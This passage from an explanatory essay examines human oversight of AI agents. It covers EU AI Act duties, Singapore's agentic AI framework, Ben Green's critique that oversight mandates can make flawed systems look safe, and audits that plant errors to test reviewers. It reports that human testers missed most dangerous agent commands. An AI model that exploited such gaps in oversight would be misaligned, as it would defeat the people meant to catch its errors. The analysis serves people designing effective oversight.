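The EU's AI Act makes several of these controls legal duties for high-risk systems, which include many systems for hiring and for deciding who gets credit or public benefits. A refund agent would normally not be high-risk.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system's provider | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
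| 14 | The system's provider | People can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it |
| 26 | The organisation using the system | Overseers have the competence, training, authority and support they need; the organisation monitors the system, suspends it if it poses a serious risk, and keeps its logs for at least six months |

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. Amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

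Article 26 requires more than having a person in the process. That person must also have support, which an employee with 20 seconds per case arguably lacks. But the Act does not set a share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company could train its reviewers, give them a stop button and keep every log, and still not know whether they notice errors.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, is voluntary but deals more directly with agents. It advises companies to limit what an agent can reach before they deploy it, divide responsibility clearly among the people and companies involved, and require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also warns about automation bias and advises companies to check that human oversight stays effective. A shop could do this by planting wrong refunds in its review queue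 to see whether reviewers catch them.

### Whether required oversight can make a bad system look safe

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight of algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. The requirement still lets an agency justify adopting a flawed system by pointing to the person who has the final say. It also shifts responsibility from the officials who chose the system to the front-line worker who failed to correct it.

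The first step of this argument has held up well. Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands, and a rule requiring their approval would have made the process look much safer than it was. Utah's reply to its licensing board is the kind of reassurance Green has in mind, because it relies on physicians to catch the AI's errors when nobody had measured how well they could do so.

One reply is that oversight covers more than approving individual decisions. Setting a spending cap, auditing a sample and suspending an agent are all human oversight, and none requires anyone to spot an error while approving a decision. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Johann Laux, 2023) makes the related argument that institutions should expect overseers to be fallible and design around it, as democracies do with officials. Reviewing individual cases can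 also work. Swedish radiologists found more cancers when an AI helped decide which mammograms needed a second reader, although that workflow had been tested in a large trial and most workflows have not been.

There may be reasons other than accuracy to keep a person involved. A customer whose claim the agent refused may want to put their case to a person who can change the decision. That justifies a right of appeal, which is different from having an employee approve 200 refusals a day.

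Green argues that agencies should first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and that any human oversight they rely on works in practice. The public or its representatives should then be able to review that case before the agency adopts the system. This proposal requires much more than naming an overseer, but it doesn't call for removing people and leaving the algorithm to decide alone. The replies above mostly don't conflict with it.

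Some of the evidence exists only once a system is in use. Nobody can fully measure how physicians review real renewals before there are any. But Doctronic could have first tested its AI and physicians on old renewal requests, with some unsafe ones mixed in, and reported how many of the unsafe requests each caught. This would have put no patient at risk and given the licensing board results to examine before the launch.
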